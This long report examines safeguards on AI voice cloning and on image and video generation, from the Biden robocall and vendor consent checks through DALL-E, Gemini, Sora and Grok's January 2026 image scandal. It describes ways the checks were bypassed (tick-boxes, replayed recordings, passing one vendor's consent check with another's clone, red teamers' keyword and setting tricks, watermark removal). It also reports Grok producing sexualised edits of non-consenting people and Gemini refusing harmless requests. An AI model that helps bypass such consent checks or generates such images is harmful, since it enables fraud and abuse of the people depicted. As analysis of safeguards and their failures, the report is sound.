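In January 2024, two months before OpenAI's preview of Voice Engine, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary election. The voice came from technology made by ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. In February, the US communications regulator, the FCC, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million.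 A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

The FCC's rule applies no matter which company's model produces the voice, while a developer can restrict only its own models. But the rule can deter only callers who expect the authorities to find them, and many fraudsters operate from abroad.

ElevenLabs responded by banning the cloning of politicians who were running for office. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* describes how its journalists got around the ban. That spring, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to clone the voices of eight politicians with six tools. Michigan Public's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reports that ElevenLabs blocked the American and British voices but cloned the continental European ones, and that the other five tools produced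 every voice the group tried.

Impersonators later targeted officials' contacts as well as voters. In May 2025, the FBI warned that people were posing as senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages. That summer, the State Department told its diplomats that someone imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and had left Signal voicemails for at least two of those people. Voicemail is an easy format for an impostor because the recipient cannot ask questions.

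### How much money cloned voices take

The largest official figures cover imposter scams in general, whether or not they involved AI or a cloned voice. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, received reports of $3.5 billion lost to imposter scams in 2025, including about $920 million lost to people posing as government agencies. It also reports a 40% rise in complaints about government imposters, and attributes part of the rise to messages about unpaid road tolls, which don't require a voice.

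The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre that year. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the AI-related losses to investment fraud and just over $5 million to scams in which a caller pretends to be a relative or friend in distress.

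The $5 million figure is probably far too low, since it includes only victims who contacted the FBI and mentioned AI. Someone who heard a convincing clone may still think the caller was a human mimic, or may be too embarrassed to report it. Some of the investment fraud may also have used the cloned voices of celebrities. Even if the true losses from distress calls were 20 times as high, they would be about $100 million, a small fraction of what imposters take by all methods.

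### Whether people can recognise a clone

Biometric Update's *Voice clones can sound as real as human voices, says new research* describes a 2025 study from Queen Mary University of London. The researchers played people real voices, clones of real voices, and voices that ElevenLabs' software generated from a description. Listeners judged 62% of the real voices to be human, compared with 58% of the clones and 41% of the voices generated from a description.

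On these figures, a listener's suspicion is very weak evidence that a voice is a clone. Among 100 clones and 100 real voices, listeners would call 42 of the clones and 38 of the real voices artificial, so they would be right about 53% of the time when they called a voice artificial. They were somewhat better at spotting invented voices, which gave OpenAI some reason to open described voices to more customers first. But ElevenLabs' invented voices from 2025 may have been easier to spot than OpenAI's from 2026.

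A fraudster posing as a relative also needs the voice to pass for that relative's. Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested this in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). Listeners who heard a real recording and a clone of the same speaker judged the two voices to be the same person about 80% of the time. They identified a clone as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

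Victims of a real scam call could be better or worse at noticing a fake voice than the listeners in these experiments. They could be better because the listeners did not know the speakers, whereas a mother knows how her son talks and can ask him something only he would know. They could be worse because the listeners knew that some voices were artificial and did not have to judge a caller who was crying or demanding bail money over a poor phone line. Families can avoid relying on their hearing by agreeing on a password, or by hanging up and calling back on a known number.

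### Consent checks at other companies

The testing organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning companies in March 2025 and concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse* that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami and IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) give the details. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, tested Speechify again for its *Draft Complaint* (2026).

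| Company and year of test | Check before cloning | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, PlayHT and Lovo, 2025 | A tick-box | Tick the box |
| Speechify, 2026 | A script to read aloud and a tick-box | Say anything else, or upload a recording |
| Resemble AI, 2025 | A recording made in real time | Play an existing recording from a computer |
| Descript, 2025 | A spoken consent statement | Make the statement with another company's clone |

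The Consumer Federation of America found that Speechify's software did not check what the user said, so the script seems to be little improvement on what Consumer Reports had found, which was only a tick-box. The federation's testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and recreated the message from the New Hampshire calls. The federation was arguing for legal action against Speechify, so it presents one side, but anyone with a Speechify account could repeat the tests.

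A company may also apply a stronger check only to its more expensive product. For *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent*, Proof News journalists tested the $5 version of ElevenLabs' product. When they raised the issue with the company, a spokesperson pointed to voice verification in the professional version, which cost $99 a month.

xAI launched its own cloning feature on 1 May 2026. According to the announcement, xAI's *Custom Voices*, the user reads out a phrase, which the system transcribes and checks in real time. It then compares that voice with the one in a longer recording. xAI stated that users cannot clone an existing recording or anyone else's voice, but it published no test results. Social Media Today commented that it remained to be seen how the process would work in practice.

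xAI's developer guide, also titled *Custom Voices*, makes that assurance look less complete. As of October 2026, customers could make up to 30 voices through xAI's website. Customers with an Enterprise contract could also create voices through the API by supplying only an audio file. The guide does not mention a spoken phrase for that method, so it is unclear whether the same check applies. xAI offered the feature only in the United States and excluded Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data.

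The method that defeated Descript's check may also work against OpenAI's and xAI's. A fraudster could clone a victim's voice with a tool that has lax checks, have the clone speak the required words, and submit a second clip of the clone as the sample. The two recordings would match because both came from the same clone. OpenAI's consent sentence is fixed and public, so the fraudster could prepare that recording in advance. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate got past three tools' checks in much the same way.

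This weakness is limited, because the fraudster must already have a clone good enough to pass. Cloning the voice again at a stricter company is worthwhile only if that company's product is better, for example because it can hold a live conversation. OpenAI's eligibility rule probably protects more people than its consent sentence, since a business that applies through a sales team is much easier to trace than an anonymous account.

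None of these checks applies to open-source cloning software that people run on their own computers. Consumer Reports' researcher acknowledged this in an article by Thomas Claburn of The Register.

### What OpenAI's delay prevented

OpenAI's restrictions prevented anonymous users from cloning voices with its products, or at least made it much harder. The long testing period before the public used Advanced Voice Mode also let the company find and reduce cases in which the chatbot accidentally answered in a user's own voice.

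Withholding Voice Engine probably did not reduce overall voice fraud by much. In 2024, a fraudster could pay another company a few dollars to imitate someone's grandson, and listeners would have had trouble recognising the clone as fake. Nobody has published a count of fraudulent clones by provider, so the size of the effect is unknown. It would be larger if Voice Engine was much better than its rivals, or if releasing it to OpenAI's many users would have introduced cloning to people who would never have looked for it.

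The preset-voice rule for GPT-4o may have mattered more. In 2024, a typical cloning tool turned a typed script into a recording. Fraudsters could pair one with a chatbot, but the slow replies might have made victims suspicious. GPT-4o replied fast enough to avoid this problem, so if it had accepted any voice sample, one person could have run many live calls at once, each in the voice of a different victim's relative. GPT-4o's advantage over other tools was temporary. By May 2026, xAI's customers could use cloned voices in live conversation, although xAI's consent check, if it works, should keep out most impostors.

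Restrictions on cloning also don't stop impostors who don't need to sound like a particular person. The Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify with scripts that included a call from the tax authority and a call about an unpaid delivery fee. Either script would work with any confident adult voice, including a preset voice or one generated from a description. OpenAI's policies forbid such deception, but enforcing them depends on monitoring what the voice says and how customers use it. For this kind of fraud, letting every API customer generate voices from descriptions adds little risk beyond that of the preset voices already available.

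OpenAI also hoped to give society time to prepare. In March 2024, it urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. In July 2025, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted voices as proof, and called this terrifying. A longer delay at OpenAI would not have protected their customers from voice clones made with other tools.

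## Releasing image and video generation in stages

A realistic picture of a real person can deceive people much as a cloned voice can, and it can also humiliate the person it shows. OpenAI at first tried to keep recognisable people out of its generated images, then relaxed the rules over several releases. It did something similar with video, starting from stricter rules.

### DALL-E 2 in 2022

DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, is the clearest early example of releasing image generation in stages. OpenAI first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in spring 2022, then let anyone sign up about six months later.

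| 2022 | Who could use it | Realistic faces |
|---|---|---|
| April | 200 trusted users | OpenAI asked users not to share them |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | The same request applied |
| June | The same growing group | OpenAI began to allow realistic images of invented people |
| July | A million people invited from the waitlist | Filters rejected uploads of realistic faces and requests for public figures |
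| September | Anyone | Users could upload and edit photos of real people who had consented |

At first, OpenAI only asked users to observe its limit on faces. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) wrote that OpenAI believed this request had been effective in limiting harm. That is plausible, since the users were a small group who had waited for access and could lose it. A company cannot rely on voluntary compliance from a million users, and by the time of *DALL·E now available in beta* (OpenAI, 2022), the company was using technical blocks, along with techniques meant to stop the model from generating photorealistic faces of real individuals.

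On 19 September, OpenAI told users by email that they could upload faces again. According to Gizmodo (2022), the company said people missed trying hairstyles on themselves and editing family photos, and a reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL-E to show patients possible results. OpenAI said its filters had become better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content, with fewer false alarms. Gizmodo quotes no error rates from the email. Users needed the consent of anyone in a photo, but a rule like this depends largely on users' honesty.

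### Why the low rate of violations says little

By 18 May 2022, users had made over 3 million images. OpenAI flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations of its content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those and closed the accounts responsible, so confirmed violations made up less than 0.015% of downloaded or shared images. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, reviewers would have confirmed at most about 450 violations at that rate.

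This was a good result for the preview, but it is weak evidence of what would happen under open access. OpenAI had chosen the first users, and someone planning to harass an ex-partner was unlikely to be among them. The rate also leaves out violations that OpenAI's systems failed to flag, and the company did not publish an estimate of their number. OpenAI had also asked users not to share realistic faces, so the preview could reveal little about what people would do with them.

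Open access also meant far more images. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports that 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day by late September. If people downloaded or shared every image, and confirmed violations occurred at the preview's maximum rate, there would be up to 300 a day. More violations could then occur in two days than in the whole preview up to mid-May, even if new users behaved as well as the trusted ones.

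The preview was more useful for finding faults that ordinary users come across. Early users flagged biased images, for example, and OpenAI used their reports to help evaluate a new technique that made pictures of people more diverse.

### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI also began with a limited release of Stable Diffusion. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reports that just over a thousand researchers got the code in August 2022, and that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures. On 22 August, the company released the whole model, so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home (Willison, 2022).

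Stable Diffusion came with a classifier to block offensive images, but users could switch it off. Its licence banned uses such as breaking the law and generating false information, but Stability AI had little means of enforcing the ban on people's home computers. ActuIA reports that people on the forum 4chan were using a leaked copy to make nude images before the public release. Stability AI (2023) later told the US Congress that it released its models openly "to promote access for all".

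OpenAI restored face uploads four weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release. Competition may have influenced the timing, but OpenAI gave other reasons and had been loosening its rules since June. By then, the restriction was mainly an obstacle to people who lacked the equipment, skill or interest to run a model themselves. Open models later helped supply a market for sexual deepfakes.

### DALL-E 3 and public figures

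DALL-E 3, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October 2023, is a better example of a company learning from a limited release. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a trial of an early version with a small group of users. In an analysis of more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI found about 3,500 images that contained public figures. The model sometimes produced images of public figures even when the user hadn't named any, for instance when asked for "a famous pop-star".

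A list of blocked names cannot stop a request that doesn't include a name, so OpenAI added several controls. ChatGPT refused some requests and rewrote others. For example, it replaced "Kim Jong-un" with "a political leader" in a request to show him playing the ukulele on a Hawaiian beach. OpenAI also expanded its list of blocked names and added an output classifier to remove public figures from the results.

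OpenAI then tested the changes on 500 artificial requests for public figures. The early version had produced a public figure in 2.5% of the images, and the launch version produced none. On 500 harder prompts from the trial, 0.7% still produced an image of a public figure. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image system refused 29.0%, and the rest produced images without public figures.

These results show that the controls worked against the kinds of request OpenAI had already seen, but they are weaker evidence that the controls would stop people who deliberately look for a way around them. Red teamers found they could generate images of well-known people by using suggestive keywords in place of a name. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of large-scale misuse of DALL-E 2 for misinformation over the previous year. It is unclear how much of that was due to the restrictions, rather than to a lack of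 interest or images that were not yet convincing enough.

### Google's pause on images of people

Google added image generation to its chatbot, Gemini, in early February 2024. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) describes how critics, including Elon Musk, attacked it for misrepresenting the race of historical figures. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launch.

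Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes for Gemini's image generation errors. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those for people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests.

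Google blocked Gemini from generating any images of people because it could not quickly separate the good pictures from the bad ones. Deepfakes were not its main concern, since it had already tuned Gemini to avoid depicting real people. The block was broad, but users could still generate landscapes and animals while Google worked on the fault.

A small trial might well have caught the problem, because it arose from ordinary requests, not attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI had seen a milder version while developing DALL-E 3. When ChatGPT rewrote prompts to add detail about people, it sometimes added people the user didn't want, such as a middle-aged Filipino man in a request for tiny potato kings. OpenAI later tested GPT-4o's image generator on prompts such as one for America's founding fathers, and the people had the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E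 3.

In late August 2024, after a pause of about six months, Google announced that it would again let users generate images of people, with a newer model, Imagen 3. It began with paying subscribers, in English, and continued to exclude photorealistic images of identifiable individuals and any depiction of minors. The company credited technical improvements and further testing but gave no error rates in its announcement.

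### GPT-4o and the move to opt-outs

OpenAI had tried to prevent DALL-E from generating any image of a public figure. When it released GPT-4o's image output in March 2025, it said in an addendum to the GPT-4o system card that it would allow images of adult public figures, subject to the same safeguards as edited photographs of other people. These included bans on erotic content and some violent and hateful images. OpenAI still sought to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors. Adult public figures who did not want to be depicted could opt out.

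OpenAI argued that the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Jang, who by then oversaw model behaviour at the company, also argued that employees of AI labs should not decide what people may create, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. These are reasonable arguments for the value of the images, but OpenAI gave no evidence of how often people had tried to misuse images of public figures under the old rule. It promised to monitor use after launch.

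An opt-out also shifts work onto the people depicted. A senator has to learn that the option exists and ask for it, perhaps separately at every company with an image generator.

OpenAI was more cautious about children and did not let users edit photographs of them at launch. To enforce this, it built a classifier that sorted uploads into photorealistic children, photorealistic adults and everything else. In a test, the classifier recognised 97% of the photorealistic children but only 78% of the photorealistic adults, because OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children. Some young-looking adults would therefore have been unable to edit pictures of themselves.

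According to the addendum, letting the chat model refuse requests, in addition to using the filters, cut the rate of unsafe results on red teamers' prompts from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, the extra refusals made almost no difference to either rate.

### What happens when a filter misses something

Once a company allows images of real people, it depends on its filters to separate acceptable ones from harmful ones. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test with 3,112 prompts designed to produce various kinds of forbidden images. The standard version of the model generated 685 such images. Checking the prompts would have caught 77.2% of them, and checking the finished images would have caught 87.3%. Both checks together would have caught 96.1% and missed 27 images.

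If the two checks had failed independently, about 20 images would have got past both. The actual number was close to that, so the second check added nearly as much protection as it could.

The two ChatGPT Images 2.5 models followed in September 2026. OpenAI reports that 1.09% of difficult prompts to the larger model led to an unsafe image reaching the user, compared with 1.64% for its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a two-thirds chance of getting at least one unsafe image. In practice, the chance varies with the request, and a company can suspend the account of someone who keeps trying.

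The 1.09% is not directly comparable with DALL-E 3's 0.7%, which measured something less serious. DALL-E 3's failures were images of public figures, most of which might have been harmless. A mistake under a ban on all public figures usually lets through an ordinary picture of a celebrity, while every violation missed under a ban on only harmful pictures is one the company considers harmful. The broader ban has a margin of safety, but it also blocks a great deal of satire and schoolwork.

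### Sora's first release

OpenAI announced Sora, its video generator, in February 2024 and released it that December. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that before the release, more than 300 early users from over 60 countries made at least 500,000 requests, and outside red teamers tested more than 15,000 generations. The red teamers found that medical or fantasy settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added further safeguards. They could also use a worrying but permitted result as the starting point for something worse.

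OpenAI limited the first release to adults. At first, only a smaller, closely monitored group could upload images or videos of people, and nobody in that group could upload images of minors. OpenAI also removed public figures' names from prompts and ran classifiers on the finished videos. Such checks suit video better than live speech because users already expect to wait for a clip.

Early access also led OpenAI to loosen one safeguard before launch. Artists said a visible watermark interfered with their work, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without it. Those files still carried metadata about their origin, but most viewers never look at it.

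### Sora 2 and opt-in likeness

Sora 2, released on 30 September 2025, could generate sound to match its video and came with a social app. OpenAI first offered access through limited invitations and again restricted the use of people's likenesses. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), users could not upload videos or photorealistic images of people, or generate videos of public figures from text. The system was supposed to show real people only if they had opted in through a feature called cameo.

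To create a cameo, users recorded their voice and their face from several angles, then chose who could use the cameo. By March 2026, OpenAI had renamed the feature "characters", and its description also said that users could withdraw permission at any time and see every video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts.

Sora 2 was therefore stricter than GPT-4o's image generator, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The image generator could depict politicians unless they opted out, while Sora 2 could depict them only if they opted in. OpenAI later explained in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that it had set stricter policies for Sora than for images because Sora was more realistic and added motion and sound. This is one of the clearest cases of a developer setting different rules for the same person's likeness depending on the modality.

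OpenAI tested Sora 2's safeguards on thousands of adversarial prompts. The safeguards blocked 98.4% of the sexual videos that used someone's likeness, and wrongly blocked 2.4% of acceptable ones. But problems soon arose that a test of nudity filters would not have measured.

Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) describes fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and running from the police. Users also made videos of Princess Diana, Malcolm X and Robin Williams, whose daughter asked people to stop sending them to her. OpenAI seems to have allowed such videos deliberately, since it defended a "strong free speech" interest in depicting historical figures. Dead people cannot opt in by recording a cameo, so an opt-in rule would have excluded all of them unless their heirs could consent.

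On 16 October, about two weeks after launch, OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) reports that other estates could ask for the same. Sora therefore needed consent to depict living people but could depict the dead unless their families opted out.

The second problem was that the opt-in rule sometimes failed to protect living people. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that users generated the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice without his permission, and that he took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. In a joint statement on 20 October, published by the union (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI had the opt-in policy from the start but failed to enforce it in this case.

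People who opted in could still be harmed. *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), a letter from the American consumer group Public Citizen, cites reports of fetish videos made from the cameos of real women. The videos contained no nudity, so a nudity filter could not be expected to catch them. The women had agreed to appear in other people's videos, but presumably not in fetish videos. By March 2026, users could turn on a stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

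Public Citizen also cited researchers who got past the protections against impersonation within a day of launch, and free tools that removed Sora's watermark in under four minutes. In a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, Sora 2 produced convincing videos for 16 of 20 false claims. The letter is advocacy and relies on other people's reporting, but the NewsGuard result points to a limit of likeness controls, because a fake news report can mislead people without showing anyone they recognise.

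### Relaxing the rule on uploads

By 23 March 2026, OpenAI was letting Sora users turn photographs of family and friends into videos. The user had to declare that everyone in the picture had consented. This was a much weaker check than cameo, which required the person shown to make a recording. It resembled the tick-box that Consumer Reports had criticised at voice-cloning companies.

OpenAI tried to compensate by limiting what users could do with the photographs. It applied stricter rules to videos made from them than to those made with cameos, with further limits for pictures of children. It also put a watermark on every shared video. That may be a sensible trade, since a family can enjoy an animated holiday photo without the full range of Sora's abilities. But OpenAI published no figures on complaints, false declarations or blocked videos, so outsiders could not judge whether the first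 six months justified the change.

### Why Sora closed

OpenAI announced Sora's closure the next day, 24 March. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson attributed the decision to the company's focus and growing demand for computing power, and said Sora's researchers would continue work that could help robots. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes Altman as wanting to concentrate computing power on "automated researchers and companies", and neither he nor the spokesperson mentioned deepfakes in these explanations.

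Press reports mostly support the company's account, though they are less flattering. ARY News' *OpenAI Sora shutdown driven by massive costs and declining usage* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Sora cost about $1 million a day while its users fell from a peak of around a million to under 500,000. Tangermann's *Slopped Out* reports that the same investigation found OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding and business products. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) notes that all the leading AI companies were short of computing power. Disney, which had agreed to bring its characters to Sora, dropped a planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI.

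Critics had wanted Sora withdrawn because of the harm it did, but they may not have caused its closure. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group Witness, complained that such things seem to change for business reasons and not because of real harm (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*). He also argued that Sora had made people less sure of what they were seeing, and that this effect would outlast the app.

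The order of the shutdown fits a commercial explanation better than a safety one. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the date the app closed and 24 September as the planned end of the API. If OpenAI had considered the videos too dangerous, it would have had little reason to keep supplying them to other businesses for five more months. Legal disputes and bad publicity may have made Sora less worth keeping, but there is no direct evidence that they were decisive.

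### Who gets heard during a staged release

The table compares the main limits by when they began and what the company disclosed when it relaxed them.

| Limit | When it began | When it was relaxed | Evidence given at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2: no uploads of realistic faces | During the limited preview | September 2022 | Users' requests and a description of better filters |
| DALL-E: no public figures | During DALL-E 2's preview; stronger controls after DALL-E 3's trial | March 2025, for GPT-4o | Tests of the new filters, but no data on past misuse |
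| Gemini: no people | After public complaints | August 2024 | A description of improvements and testing |
| Sora 2: no uploads of people | Before release | By March 2026 | A description of safeguards |
| Sora 2: no videos of King | After his estate complained | No known relaxation before the app closed | None |

OpenAI set most of its limits on living people before wide release. Later, it acted on problems that affected people outside its test groups, such as King's family. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures only after an outcry from estates and the actors' union.

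This may be a general weakness of staged release for images and video. Early users report what gets in their way. DALL-E 2's users asked for faces, and Sora's artists objected to the watermark. But someone who appears in a fake video may never have used the product and has no part in the trial. Cranston had a union and King's estate had lawyers, but most people have neither, including many of those whose photographs strangers altered with xAI's Grok before the January 2026 restrictions.

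A developer could correct for this by recruiting people who are likely to be depicted, such as actors, politicians and teenagers' parents, and by giving non-users an easy way to complain from the first day. Before relaxing a rule, it could publish how many complaints it received and how many it upheld. These figures would still miss people who never discover a video of themselves, but they would come closer to measuring harm than a count of policy violations among invited users.

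## Grok's image restrictions of January 2026

OpenAI and Google set at least some limits on pictures of real people before most users had access. xAI added the main limits on its chatbot Grok only after users had made millions of sexualised images with it, many from photographs of people who had not consented. Grok posted these images publicly, so outsiders could count them without xAI's help.

In January 2026, xAI owned the social network X, and people could edit pictures with Grok both on X and in Grok's separate app and website. If they tagged the @Grok account in a post on X, it replied publicly with the edited picture. X also put an "edit image" button on uploaded pictures. Grok's app and website offered an image and video generator called Grok Imagine, to which xAI had added a "spicy mode" for adult content in August 2025.

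Requests for @Grok to undress people in photographs increased through December. On 31 December, Elon Musk, who controls xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

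### How researchers counted the images

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, made the first large count. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of @Grok's images without filtering for content, classified them with one of Google's Gemini models, and checked 100 by hand. The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of the images Grok had posted publicly on X, which numbered 4.6 million according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

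| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the sample | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
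| Estimated total | None given | 1.8 million in nine days | 3.0 million in 11 days |

These estimates are closer than they look. Women appeared in 81% of Bouchaud's minimal-attire images, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all the images, close to the Times' 41%. The Center's figure is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

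Other researchers published hourly rates, which vary much more. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a rate of about 6,700 an hour from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher who watched the account for 24 hours. The Center's total works out at about 11,400 an hour. Indicator cites a "conservative" estimate of roughly one a minute from Copyleaks, an AI-detection company. Copyleaks counted only images it judged non-consensual in the stream it was observing on 31 December, when the surge had barely begun.

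The larger counts do not measure consent. A swimsuit picture would count as sexualised even if it showed an invented person or the user who requested it. But most requests probably involved someone else's picture. Bouchaud found that 95% of posts tagging @Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. These figures include ordinary questions to the chatbot as well as requests for images.

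Estimates of how many images showed minors are less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample, or 0.5%. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that this amounts to an estimated 23,338 images in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any errors in judging age would widen it. Bouchaud reported that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of those people were not in minimal attire. A manual review of that group found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. If the same rate held across the Center's 4.6 million images, the total would be about 7,000. Bouchaud used a narrower definition and an earlier period, which may explain much of the gap.

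### What each restriction covered

Of the degrees of restriction described at the start, xAI used limits on audience and type of content, usually on one surface at a time. It never switched off image output altogether.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What it narrowed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only subscribers could get images from @Grok | Audience, on one surface | The edit button, and Grok's app and website |
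| 14 January | @Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing | Content, on one surface | Other edits by subscribers, and Grok's app and website |
| 14 January | X would block such images wherever they were illegal | Content, in some countries, for Grok on X | Other countries, and Grok's app and website |
| March | Users could stop @Grok from altering pictures they uploaded | Particular pictures, on one surface | Edits made without tagging @Grok |
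| March | Only subscribers could use Grok Imagine | Audience, on another surface | The same images, for subscribers |

### The subscription rule of 9 January

On 9 January, @Grok began telling non-subscribers that image generation and editing were for paying users. CNN found, in a report carried by KEYT, that the restriction applied only to people who tagged the account. Anyone could still use the edit button on X. Grok's separate app also remained free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

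The rule could have improved safety by making users easier to identify, since subscribers would have a credit card on file. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that this argument was unconvincing because payment details would not reliably identify the culprit.

The change did greatly reduce the number of people who could use the public account. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a follow-up to Bouchaud's count, reports that verified users accounted for 22% of @Grok's images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. If those users kept making as many images as before, and few others subscribed, the total would have fallen by nearly 78%. Conger and colleagues confirm that the number of images fell significantly.

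However, a subscription rule does not limit the kinds of images paying users can request. AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction" and left the capability in place. The criticism seems fair, though a large cut in abusive images is valuable even when the company profits from it.

### The clothing block of 14 January

Five days later, X announced that it had blocked the @Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirms that the block applied to subscribers too. X also promised to block such images for all Grok users on X in places where they were illegal. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* lists the United Kingdom as one of these places.

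AI Forensics found that by 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of @Grok's images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half in the first sample. X announced the block only on the 14th, but AI Forensics' reading of the data suggests that X may have introduced filters earlier. Subscribers may also have asked for different images than non-subscribers did, or become more careful once the scandal was in the news.

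If verified users kept producing images at their earlier rate and the share showing people in minimal attire fell from 53% to 10%, the number of such images in public replies would have dropped by about 96%. This is a rough estimate, and the restrictions may not have caused the whole drop. The surge had begun as something of a craze, and part of it might have faded anyway. But a fall this steep within two weeks, alongside new limits on both users and content, is good evidence that the restrictions reduced public output.

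The content rule was narrow. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A rule based on how much skin clothing covers is easier to enforce than one based on consent, because a classifier can assess the clothing from the picture alone, but it misses images that humiliate people in other ways. AI Forensics cites the example of removing a Muslim woman's hijab. The resulting image might show less skin than an ordinary holiday photograph and still be a serious violation.

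### Tests of Grok's private chatbot

Nine Reuters reporters tested the private chatbot after the announcement. They submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another, with their colleagues playing people who had not consented. They asked for sexualised or humiliating edits, but not for full nudity or explicit sex acts. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results.

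| Dates | Requests | Requests Grok fulfilled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

With so few requests, the difference between the two rounds could easily be due to chance. In 31 of the 45 cases in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. This was enough information to identify the abuse without a difficult guess about consent, but Grok described a request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

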